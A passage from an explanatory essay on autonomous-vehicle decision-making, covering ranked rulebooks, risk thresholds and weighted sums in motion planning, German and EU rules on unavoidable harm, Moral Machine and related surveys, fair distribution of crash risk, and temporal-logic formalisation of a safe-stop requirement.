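With a threshold of 1.0 in 100 million, neither route exceeds the limit, so the vehicle chooses by the passenger's time and takes the ten-minute route. If each of Waymo's roughly 357,000 weekly rides in California carried that risk, there would be a serious injury about every five years. With a threshold of 0.95 in 100 million, only the slow route is acceptable. If no route meets the threshold, the vehicle takes the one that exceeds it least. Under this rule, the robotaxi with the failed camera would drive to the approved area whenever the risk of that journey is acceptable.

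The drawback is that once a route's risk is below the threshold, reducing it further makes no difference to the choice. A ten-minute route with a risk of 0.99 would be chosen over an eleven-minute route with a risk of 0.01.

A weighted sum avoids this by converting everything into one unit. If one serious injury counts as a billion minutes, about 24 human lifetimes, the added safety of the slow route in the first example is worth one minute, but the route takes fifty minutes longer, so the vehicle takes the fast one. It would take the slow one only if an injury counted as more than 50 billion minutes. The billion-minute weight correctly favours the eleven-minute route. But under a weighted sum, a large enough time saving can justify any risk, and the people at risk may be pedestrians who gain nothing from the trip. Germany's 2017 ethical rules put the protection of people above this kind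 of calculation.

Designers can also group the rules into levels and use a different method at each level. For example, the top level could cover only risk above the threshold, and the level below could weigh the remaining risk against travel time. This gives sensible answers in both examples and still limits how much risk the vehicle can take to save a passenger time.

| Method | 10 min at 1.0, or 60 min at 0.9 | 10 min at 0.99, or 11 min at 0.01 | Main cost |
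|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 60 min | 11 min | Tiny reductions in risk outweigh everything else |
| Threshold of 1.0 | 10 min | 10 min | Improvements below the threshold count for nothing |
| Weights (one injury = 1 billion minutes) | 10 min | 11 min | Enough saved time can justify any risk |
| Threshold first, then weights | 10 min | 11 min | Someone must defend two numbers |

### How a rulebook works

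Real driving involves far more than two principles, and even official advice can conflict. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, found an example in Singapore's driving handbooks. One handbook recommends leaving a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked beside such a line, a driver may be unable to pass it without going against one of the handbooks.

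In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a general way to handle such conflicts and used it on the cars of nuTonomy, a driverless-car company owned by Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of ranked rules that applies to whole outcomes, meaning the movements of the vehicle and everyone around it.

Each rule is a violation score, which is zero if the outcome complies and rises with the seriousness of the breach. A speed limit of 45 km/h could score 1 for any breach, but then a car that had to exceed the limit briefly would not lower its score by slowing down again. A better score is the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the highest excess speed. For harm, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking then lowers the score even when a collision is unavoidable,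 because the energy falls with the square of the speed. No outcome is forbidden outright, so the vehicle can always choose the least bad one.

Two rules may be ranked one above the other, ranked equally, or left unranked. Wongpiromsarn gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of a pair that could be left unranked.

Ranking the rules also ranks the outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule on which *x* scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* scores better. If the rules form a single order with no ties, this is strict priority. If some pairs of rules are unranked, some outcomes are not comparable, and the engineers may choose between them.

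Suppose a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane. Censi and colleagues compare four paths, using simple scores of 0 and 1.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stays behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c: passes with a wider gap | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third shortest |
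| d: makes a wider detour | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them but are not ranked against each other. Path a is therefore worse than the others despite its length, and c is better than d because it is shorter, but b cannot be compared with c or d. Path b is best if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and c is best if the order is reversed. The researchers tested both rankings on the same scene in the planner for a Renault Zoe test car. The planned path stayed in the lane under one ranking and crossed the boundary under the other.

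In that test, the clearance score measured how far the gap fell short of a chosen distance. Once the gap reached that distance, the score was zero, so the car gained nothing by swinging wider.

### Adding detail without reversing the ranking

A rulebook can start out incomplete, for example as a set of international rules to which each country adds its own. Three operations make it more specific:

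1. **Priority refinement** ranks two rules whose order was open, as in the choice between lane keeping and clearance.
2. **Aggregation** merges rules of equal rank into one score, for example a weighted sum.
3. **Augmentation** adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Censi and colleagues prove that if one outcome was strictly better than another before any of these changes, it still is afterwards. Adding a rule at the top would break this guarantee, because the new rule could overturn any comparison made by the rules below it.

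In one example of aggregation, a car must change lanes shortly before a junction. One score penalises changing lanes too close to the junction, and the other penalises turning away from the direction of the lane. If turning has no weight, the car scores best by changing lanes as early as possible, however sharply it has to turn. A positive weight on turning makes a gentler, later change worthwhile. A rulebook can therefore use weights among comfort or convenience rules and still give safety strict priority over all of them.

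### Ranking collisions by fault

Censi and colleagues also propose splitting the collision rule in two, so that avoiding collisions that are the vehicle's fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause. They tested this with a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. At its maximum braking of 3.5 m/s², the car needed about 12.9 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision.

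When all collisions ranked equally, the best path was to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, the best path was to stay in lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, because the car would not be to blame, even though it would hit at a higher speed.

The researchers say this example fully captures the idea behind responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). It also has the same weakness as RSS, since ranking by fault can make a crash more severe. There is still a case for ranking by fault, because drivers in the opposite lane rely on others to stay out of it, and a car that swerves may misjudge what is there. Wongpiromsarn mentions a Tesla in Romania that swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and collided with an oncoming car. A compromise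 would be to use fault only to decide between collisions of similar severity.

### Planners that follow a ranking

A ranking is useful on the road only if the planner can find the best path in a fraction of a second. Minimum-violation planning looks for the path that breaks the rules least when the vehicle can't follow all of them. To find it, the planner may have to consider every combination of followed and broken rules. Six rules have 64 combinations, and each additional rule doubles the number.

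Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid this by converting the ranking into a single reward. A path earns a fixed number of points for each rule it follows, and each rule is worth more than all the lower ones combined. With their settings, six rules are worth about 66, 33, 16, 8, 4 and 2 points. The lower five add up to about 63, so following all of them cannot make up for breaking the top one. Weights can therefore reproduce strict priority, as long as a path earns either all of a rule's points or none.

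The planner first compares 7,776 rough paths, which combine different accelerations and steering angles, and then adjusts the best one in small steps. Its six rules, from highest to lowest, are to avoid collisions, not cross a solid line, not cross a dashed line, end up aligned with the lane, drive at 2 m/s or more, and drive at 15 m/s or less. Veer and colleagues simulated several encounters with a stationary car:

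- When the vehicle was too fast to stop and there was a gap in the next lane, it crossed the dashed line.
- When another car filled that gap, it crossed the solid line onto the shoulder.
- When it was slow enough to stop, it stopped and broke only the minimum-speed rule.

On a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, the planner computed each of these plans in less than a tenth of a second. The simulation was easier than a real street because the planner received the other cars' future movements instead of having to predict them.

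The vehicle that stopped would not set off again while the obstacle stayed there, because both line rules ranked above making progress. In nuTonomy's example, the rule against being blocked ranks highest, so the car drives around the obstacle. Under the German act, the vehicle waits, but a remote supervisor can approve a way past it.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes an algorithm that checks driving policies against the rules in order, starting with the highest-ranked. For each rule, it keeps the policies whose risk is below a threshold, or those that come closest if none is, and considers only these for the next rule. It can stop at any time and report how far its answer might be from the best one. This works only if the designer knows a limit on how fast risk can change as the policy changes. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using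 Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) also present planning methods based on ranked rules.

### Too much of the top rule

A planner that is scored higher for every small gain in safety tends to over-satisfy the top rule. It might crawl past an empty pavement or brake for someone who is walking away from the road. Each choice slightly improves the score on the top rule, so the resulting delay, discomfort and confusion for other drivers never count.

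Even a planner designed to follow a ranking of rules can choose a path that the ranking places lower. Veer and colleagues need a smooth reward so that the computer can improve a path step by step. They therefore replace all-or-nothing points with a steep curve, on which a path that only just keeps a rule earns less than the full amount. Suppose one path keeps all six rules but passes an obstacle with a safety margin of only 0.05 on their scale. With the steepness they use in an illustration, it loses about 12 of the 66 points for avoiding collisions. A path that stops well clear of the obstacle loses only the 4 points for minimum speed, so the planner would stop, although under the official ranking it should drive on. A steeper curve reduces the problem but gives the computer less guidance on how to improve a path.

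Their reward also includes a small bonus for satisfying rules by a wide margin, which breaks ties between paths that satisfy the same rules. On an empty road, if both speed rules use the same scale, the bonus is largest at 8.5 m/s (31 km/h), halfway between the two limits. The vehicle would therefore tend towards that speed, even though it is allowed to drive at 54 km/h.

Excessive caution can also increase the danger. Wongpiromsarn describes a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. There is at least a 0.1% chance that one of them steps out, whatever the car does. If the car slows down gently, some may think it is giving way, and the chance rises to 1%. If someone then steps out, the car hits them at about 13 m/s. Slowing gently therefore makes a collision ten times as likely and only slightly reduces the impact speed. Braking hard to a stop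 or shifting one metre sideways would avoid the collision.

The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first and staying in the lane second, with traffic flow and comfort below them. The best choice depends on what counts as acceptable.

| What the designers accept | Best choice |
|---|---|
| A 0.1% chance of a collision | Keep going at 15 m/s |
| Any chance of a collision, if the impact is no faster than about 14 m/s | Slow down gently |
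| No collision, and no leaving the lane position by 1 metre | Brake to a stop |
| No collision, but a shift of 1 metre | Move over and keep going |

A car allowed no risk of collision and no change of position must stop every time it approaches people on a pavement. This is the problem of the two routes on the scale of a street. A car designed with only the worst possible impact in mind slows down gently, and so hits more people. The probabilities are invented, and a real limit would have to be far stricter than 0.1%, because if each of Waymo's weekly rides in California passed one such group at a 0.1% risk, its cars would hit about 357 people a week.

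### What people prefer

Researchers can also compare a ranking with people's preferences. In Reasonable Crowd, a dataset Helou and colleagues published in 2021, people chose the path they preferred from pairs of possible paths in 92 traffic scenes. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) report in *ScenicRules* that a typical participant agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so no single ranking could satisfy everyone.

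*ScenicRules* tests driving software against 19 rules. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to rank that many rules, so Chang and colleagues sort them into seven groups and rank the groups. When comparing with human preferences, they put safety-critical rules first, then staying on the correct part of the road, keeping clear of others, driving predictably and taking precautions. They left progress and comfort out of this comparison because of limits in the data.

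The *ScenicRules* ranking matched the majority preference in 80.9% of cases. The rulebook that Helou and colleagues combined with a learned decision tree reached 78.4%, and the best purely learned model reached 82.3%. These differences are too small to show that one approach is better. But the *ScenicRules* ranking did not use the human answers, and an engineer can trace each of its decisions to the rule that caused it.

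Agreement rose to 86% when Chang and colleagues chose a separate ranking for each scene, and they conclude that people's priorities depend on context. This is weak evidence, because they picked each ranking to fit the answers for that same scene, so agreement was almost bound to rise. A scene in which several pedestrians walk close to the vehicle is more convincing. The standard ranking makes the vehicle swerve to restore the gap, but most participants wanted it to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem and a sudden swerve would be hard to predict.

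In other cases, the order of the principles depends on context. An ambulance on duty may put progress above staying on the correct side of the road. In dense traffic, predictable driving becomes more important. A vehicle with weakened brakes should give more weight to precautions and to keeping its distance, so a fault may change the order as well as where the vehicle stops. The vehicle must detect these changes correctly, because an error could leave it with the wrong priorities for the whole manoeuvre.

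The exact wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. In one test, Chang and colleagues changed the rule about the correct side of the road so that it applied to the vehicle's centre instead of its whole body. The change altered which path was preferred in 69 comparisons and which rule decided the outcome in 171.

They also tested two simple driving programs in 200 ordinary scenes and 27 near-accidents, most of them based on real collision reports. In each set of tests, the programs broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs. These figures exaggerate how badly the programs normally drive, because the tests searched for failures and counted minor breaches. In one scene, an oncoming car turned across the vehicle's path. The vehicle hit it in one run and swerved off the permitted road area in another. Both runs broke three rules, so a simple count would rate them equally, but the ranking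 rates the collision as worse.

### Who should set the ranking

Censi and colleagues think the priorities that concern safety and liability should be set by national and global regulations after a public debate, not by engineers, and that manufacturers should decide the rest. Their production software had about 15 rules, but they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups. They put human safety at the top and regard the order of the other groups as open for discussion.

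Companies know their vehicles best and can quickly correct a ranking that works badly. But a company that pays for at-fault collisions has a financial reason to put avoiding them ahead of avoiding worse collisions that someone else would pay for. Survey participants choose between paths on a screen and bear none of the risk, so surveys can't replace a regulator. A regulator can still use them to learn whether a proposed ranking would produce driving that most people dislike.

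The operations for refining a rulebook suggest that a regulator could publish a short, incomplete ranking, and companies could add detail that is guaranteed not to reverse it. The German act already ranks human life above other interests and traffic law above finishing the journey, but Britain's ten draft principles contain no such priorities.

An official ranking would achieve little if companies could choose the scores and thresholds. A company could rank pedestrian clearance above comfort, as required, but define enough clearance as ten centimetres. Its vehicles would then comply with the ranking even if they passed people at that distance whenever this made the ride smoother. A regulator would therefore have to set the scores and thresholds, as well as the order, for the rules that protect people. To do this, it would have to state publicly how much risk to people is acceptable, a figure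 that none of the official texts contains.

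## When someone will be harmed whatever the vehicle does

A vehicle with a full ranking of rules and an official limit on risk can still end up with no harmless option. Suppose a robotaxi's brakes fail on a steep street with two people on the crossing ahead. The software can keep going straight, steer onto the pavement, where one person is standing, or steer into a wall, which would stop the car but injure its passenger. "Avoid harming people" counts against all three paths, so it doesn't help choose between them. The stopping principle doesn't help either, because no path ends in a safe stop.

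To choose a path, the programmers need to know whether two injuries are worse than one, and whether it matters that the person on the pavement was in no danger until the car turned. They also need to know whether the passenger, who chose to get in, has a weaker claim to protection than people in the street, and whether the software may take anyone's age into account.

TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with a member of the commission that wrote Germany's rules, has the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But if programmers write nothing about cases where harm is unavoidable, the car will follow some default, such as braking as hard as it can and staying in its lane, and that default will determine who gets hurt.

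### What the German and EU texts decide

The German rules come from the report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The wording of the German act comes from the government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The transport committee changed other parts of the bill but left the clauses on unavoidable harm unchanged (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur*, 2021).

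| Issue | German rules (2017) | German act (2021) | EU regulation (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or property | Accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury | Consider the importance of what is at stake, with human life as the highest priority | Give the highest priority to protecting human life |
| Personal characteristics | No distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution | No weighting by personal characteristics when a danger to human lives is unavoidable | No weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable |
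| Number of victims | No "offsetting" of victims, but general programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable" | No provision | No provision |
| Passengers or people outside | Those who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved | No provision | Protection of people outside must not rank below protection of people inside |

All three texts put people above property, but the act and the regulation give top priority to human life, while the German rules cover any personal injury. A ranking by type of damage also ignores the later effects of a crash. The ethics commission's own examples are a crash that makes a road tanker spill its oil and one that cuts off electricity to a whole city region. Either could hurt more people than the collision itself. The commission kept the simple ranking because it was technically feasible and seemed likely to reduce harm in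 most cases.

The ban on weighing people by personal characteristics is the clearest of these provisions, but it is less clear when software estimates how badly someone would be hurt. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 20-year-old to die from the same impact, so an accurate estimate of harm would use age, and the car would steer towards the younger person. Under the European Commission's regulation, software must not weigh people this way, but it is also expected to take account of how vulnerable road users are. A manufacturer could probably satisfy both provisions by treating all pedestrians as equally fragile, and as more fragile than people in cars.

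The philosopher Patrick Lin describes a related problem in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016). A car that minimises injury would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, and so penalise the rider who took more care.

### Counting victims

The ethics commission found it harder to decide how the number of victims should count. It prohibits sacrificing one person to save several others, yet it allows programming that reduces the number of injuries. It reconciles these positions by arguing that when programmers write the software, nobody can tell who the victims will be, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk is in the interest of everyone, including the people it eventually harms. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

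Once particular people are in danger, the commission considers it wrong to save them by killing someone else. It relies on a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court about a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because this would turn those sacrificed into mere instruments.

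This distinction is hard to apply to software, because in an accident the car does what its programmers decided long before. If they programmed it to minimise injuries, the runaway robotaxi will turn onto the pavement. From the programmers' point of view, minimising injuries is a general rule that protects more people than it harms, but here it means sacrificing the individual on the pavement.

The commission also requires the programming to reduce the risk to every road user equally, which might decide the case. A rule that the vehicle should turn onto the pavement protects people on crossings but endangers people on pavements. Most people use both, so they may gain overall, but someone who sells newspapers on the pavement all day probably would not. Read strictly, the condition would exclude almost any safety feature. A better pedestrian detector, for example, reduces the risk to pedestrians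 more than the risk to passengers.

The commission also left one case unsettled. Suppose the car is sliding towards four people and can steer only enough to hit either three of them or one. All four are already in danger, so hitting the one would not endanger anyone new. The commission thought it reasonable to demand the fewest deaths here, but its members could not fully agree, and they asked for further research.

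The commission's position on passengers is similarly divided. Its example is a car on a hillside road that comes upon children playing and can avoid them only by driving over the cliff. The commission refuses to require the car's user to die for others, but it also says that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not. A programmer cannot fully satisfy both statements on that road. The EU regulation is easier to apply because it rules out putting passengers first. It does not require putting them last, so the runaway robotaxi could lawfully treat its passenger and the pedestrians as equals.

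Under German criminal law, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may later decide that, given the circumstances, the driver was not culpable. The commission doubted that anyone could turn such judgements into general instructions beforehand. It proposed an independent public body to learn from accidents. It also suggested treating manufacturers as the law treats makers of airbags, who are not liable for a death if they did everything reasonable to minimise the risk.

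### What people say they want

The largest study of public opinion on these choices used a website called the Moral Machine. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report the results in *The Moral Machine experiment*. In a typical session, a visitor saw 13 accidents in which a driverless car could either stay on course or swerve, and chose who would die. The accidents varied in nine respects:

- people or pets
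- more or fewer victims
- passengers or pedestrians
- staying on course or swerving
- crossing legally or illegally
- young or old
- male or female
- fit or unfit
- high or low social status

The site recorded nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Because the site combined the features at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young instead of old raised a character's chance of being spared by 49 percentage points. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Visitors only slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers.

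These answers support the German rules on animals but contradict the ban on using age, as Awad and colleagues point out. They are weak evidence of what policy the public would accept, because the visitors were volunteers, mostly young, male and well educated, and the site gave them no way to say that a feature should not count.

*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added the option of treating both people equally, and most participants chose it for characteristics such as age, gender and status. The two results are compatible, because someone may believe that software should ignore age and still save the child if forced to pick a victim. Bigman and Gray's question is closer to the one lawmakers face, since a law can require equal treatment. But equal treatment does not determine which way the car should steer, so programmers must still add a default or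 a random choice.

People may also approve of a rule in general but reject it for themselves. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys in the United States. In one, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants liked the idea of others buying such cars but preferred a car that would protect them and their families. Their median stated likelihood of buying an autonomous vehicle was 21 out of 100 under a law requiring this sacrifice, compared with 59 without the law. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a law could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

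That warning may apply less to robotaxis, whose passengers buy a ride rather than a car. The conflict also seems weaker when the danger is a small risk rather than certain death. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey in which participants positioned a driverless car in pictures of everyday traffic. Many accepted some extra risk to themselves to make other road users safer.

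Some experimental planners use language models to choose driving actions. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 language models on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Proprietary models and larger open ones came relatively close to the human answers, but updating a model did not reliably bring it closer. Matching those answers is a doubtful goal, because a driving system that favoured the young as strongly as the website's visitors did would break the EU's rule on personal characteristics.

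### Whether these dilemmas deserve attention

Cases like the runaway robotaxi are based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases are useful for designing autonomous vehicles.

Himmelreich (2018) argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* that trolley cases rest on conflicting assumptions, because the car must have enough control to choose whom it hits but too little to avoid a crash. A car that detects two people early enough to compare them with someone on the pavement could normally have braked. Keeling (2020) replies in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that rarity does not make the cases irrelevant. A car may be able to steer but unable to stop in time, as in nuTonomy's test with two vehicles that appeared 12 metres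 ahead, and its designers are responsible for what it does then.

Better design can make such cases rarer still. The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 left the provisions on weighing lives unchanged, but it requires cars that park themselves to avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in their direction of travel. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within about 2 metres at 10 km/h, compared with 23 metres at 50 km/h, so at the lower speed it almost never has to choose between victims. If the system's operating conditions do not allow occupants, there is also no passenger to weigh against a pedestrian. However, the amendment leaves the manufacturer to specify the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the tests use an object of that size.

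Another objection is that trolley cases leave out the uncertainty of real driving. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) points out that the tram is certain to kill either five people or one, whereas a car's software can only estimate what will happen. It may have to compare a 30% chance of hitting two people with an 80% chance of hitting one, and a view about certain deaths does not show how to do this. Keeling defends the simplification on the grounds that a trolley case, like a laboratory experiment, holds everything else constant so that people can see whether one feature, such as the number of victims, matters morally. This is a good reason to use trolley cases to test principles, but programmers still need a theory of risk before they can apply the results.

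Nyholm and Smids also object that the thought experiment ignores legal responsibility and concerns one person who must act in an instant, whereas engineers, companies and regulators have years to decide and will be answerable for the result. Himmelreich adds that the problem is political in a society whose members disagree about ethics, so a fair procedure matters more than the correct answer. Keeling accepts that politics has a role but thinks people following a fair procedure still need moral arguments to consider. The German commission's work supports him. The commission was a political body with members from several professions, and much of its report discusses whether it is wrong to kill one person to save several.

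Even so, trolley cases take attention away from decisions that cars make constantly, such as Himmelreich's examples of approaching a crossing with a poor view and turning across oncoming traffic. In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2025) similarly criticise research on public opinion because trolley surveys leave out low-stakes situations and the character of the people involved. They therefore propose studying moral judgement with everyday traffic scenes in virtual reality.

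### Sharing out small risks

Every position in a lane is safer for some people than for others. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2019), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan imagine a car driving between a lorry and a cyclist. Moving slightly towards the cyclist protects the passengers and endangers the cyclist. A single pass will almost certainly hurt nobody, but over millions of passes the choice of position changes how many of the people killed are cyclists. They call this the statistical trolley problem.

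Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) built a planner that takes such effects into account, described in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. It calculates a risk for each person on each possible path:

risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on factors such as the speed of the impact and how well protected the person is. Suppose a car has a 10 in 100 million chance of hitting a cyclist as it overtakes, and the harm would be 0.8 for the cyclist and 0.1 for the passenger. Multiplying the chance by the harm gives a risk of 8 in 100 million for the cyclist and 1 in 100 million for the passenger.

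Now suppose the robotaxi can overtake the cyclist in three ways while another car approaches. The risks below are invented and are given in units of 1 in 100 million. The example leaves out waiting behind the cyclist, which would often be safer but slower.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Sum of differences | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
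| B: move towards the centre line | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| C: swing far out and cut back in sharply | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 6 |

A planner that minimises total risk chooses path A, which leaves the cyclist with most of the danger. A planner that equalises risk adds up the differences in risk between every pair of people and chooses path C, although all three would be safer on path B. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection, and it is a decisive reason not to use equality alone. A planner that protects the worst off, meaning whoever faces the highest risk, chooses path B.

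Protecting the worst off seems the fairest of the three rules here. But if each of Waymo's roughly 357,000 weekly rides in California included one such pass, path B would cause about 0.4 more injuries a year overall than path A, despite causing about 0.6 fewer serious injuries to cyclists. Path B also triples the risk to the oncoming driver, who gains nothing from the overtaking. The rule becomes less useful if "worst off" means the person facing the gravest possible injury, however unlikely. A collision could injure the cyclist equally badly on all three paths, so the rule would not help choose between them.

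Geisslinger and colleagues combine the three rules in a weighted sum. In the example, if equality and the highest risk each have a weight of 1, the planner chooses path B when the weight of total risk is between 0.5 and 6.5, path A when it is higher, and path C when it is lower. Their planner also considers who is responsible for a risk and sets a maximum acceptable risk, taking a path above that limit only as a last resort.

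They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with others, including a selfish version that considered only the risk to its own vehicle. The ethical version distributed risk more fairly and better protected people outside the vehicle, while its own occupants faced somewhat more risk. The results show that a computer can apply such rules in many kinds of traffic, but not that the weights are right. The risk estimates are also only as accurate as the predictions of where people will move and how badly a crash would hurt them.

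None of the legal texts sets the weights. The EU's rule against putting passengers first does not clearly exclude path A, because adding up the risks counts the passenger's and the cyclist's equally. The provision on vulnerability favours path B, but the regulation states only that software "should" take vulnerability into account, not how much.

A robotaxi with a failed camera faces the same problem when it chooses where to stop. Suppose stopping at once exposes the passenger and a driver behind to a risk of 30 each, while driving on to a lay-by exposes the passenger to a risk of 10 and a pedestrian on the way to a risk of 40. Driving on has the lower total risk, 50 instead of 60, but stopping at once has the lower maximum risk to any one person, 30 instead of 40.

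The German bill originally defined the minimal risk condition by the safety of other road users and third parties. The committee added the vehicle's occupants, so the act now calls for the greatest possible safety for all these groups. This prevents a manufacturer from ignoring passengers when it designs the fallback, but it does not determine which of the two stops to choose, because neither is the safest for everyone.

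## Turning a principle into something a machine can check

A program can check whether a stop gave everyone "the greatest possible safety" only after someone defines how to calculate it. "When a fault occurs, move safely to an approved stopping area" looks easier to check because it specifies an event, an action and a place. Engineers who want a computer to check such a sentence often write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a time limit. The computer applies the formula to a trace, a list of the vehicle's states at successive moments, and returns true or false. The trace may come from a simulation, a planned path or a recording of a real journey.

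### The stopping principle as a formula

A first attempt at the stopping principle is "always, if a fault occurs, then within T seconds the vehicle is stopped in an approved area". With T set to 150, this becomes:

G(fault → F[0,150](stopped ∧ approved))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | "Globally": what follows holds at every moment of the trace |
| F[0,150] | "Future": what follows holds at some moment within the next 150 seconds |
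| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| ∧, ∨, ¬ | And, or, not |
| fault | True at the moment when the vehicle registers a new fault |
| stopped | True while the vehicle stands still with its parking brake on |
| approved | True while the whole vehicle is inside an area on the approved list |

The robotaxi with the failed camera needs two minutes to reach a refuge 2 kilometres ahead at 60 km/h, which is half a minute less than the limit.

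Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff explain in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that linear temporal logic, the basic version of the language, cannot express a duration. Metric temporal logic adds time limits. Without a limit, F means only "eventually", and no recording could prove a violation, because the vehicle might still stop after the recording ends. With the limit, a recording that covers the 150 seconds after the fault is enough to prove one.

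An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the formula is satisfied by a vehicle that never leaves the depot or one whose software never registers a fault. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) note that an automated air traffic controller could likewise keep the airspace free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They therefore want regulators to specify how much traffic a system must handle as well as what it must avoid.

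### Four cases that break the formula

Suppose the camera fails in a long tunnel with no approved area in reach. The formula is then false whatever the vehicle does, so it gives the planner no help. One repair is to split it into two lines:

G((fault ∧ reachable) → F[0,150](stopped ∧ approved))

G((fault ∧ ¬reachable) → F[0,15] stopped)

The new term, "reachable", is true if, when the fault occurred, the vehicle could still get to an approved area in time. Fifteen seconds is about twice as long as a vehicle needs to stop from 100 km/h when braking at 4 m/s².

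The vehicle can now comply in the tunnel, but the requirement is weaker. If a company's software underestimates how far a damaged vehicle can drive, "reachable" will nearly always be false, and the vehicle may stop in a live lane after every fault. Bryant Walker Smith's distinction between attainable and expected stops suggests a stricter definition, under which an area is reachable if a working ADS could have driven the same vehicle there. The formula would then be false for the car that hit a deer and lost its sensors, as Smith would want. The second line also leaves out BSI's ranking of stopping places, so a live lane counts the same as a hard shoulder.

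A brake fault exposes another weakness in the formula, which covers only the end of the manoeuvre. A robotaxi with a leaking brake line could follow the car ahead too closely, hit it, carry on and park in the refuge within 150 seconds, and the formula would still be true. The translation has lost the word "safely", and a third line, G gap, restores part of its meaning. "Gap" is true while the vehicle keeps the safe following distance defined by responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), calculated using the braking it can still deliver.

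This line is false as soon as the brakes weaken. In the earlier example of two cars travelling at 20 m/s, a drop in braking from 4 to 2 m/s² raised the safe distance to 117 metres while the actual gap was 60. If the car ahead keeps its speed and the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s², the gap becomes safe again after about 2.4 seconds. The line therefore needs a grace period:

G(gap ∨ O[0,5] fault)

The operator O ("once") refers to the past, so O[0,5] fault is true if a fault occurred in the last five seconds. For five seconds after a fault, the line therefore permits any distance, even a collision. It also covers only the vehicle ahead, so pedestrians, cyclists and cars in the next lane would each need their own line.

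Now suppose the camera fails, the robotaxi sets off for the refuge, and a minute later the steering fails too. The refuge is out of reach, so the second line requires a stop within 15 seconds, and the vehicle correctly stops in its lane. But the first line still requires it to be in an approved area within 150 seconds of the camera failure, because G keeps every earlier deadline in force. The right response therefore breaks the formula. One solution is for a new fault to cancel the old deadline:

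G((fault ∧ reachable) → F[0.1,150]((stopped ∧ approved) ∨ fault))

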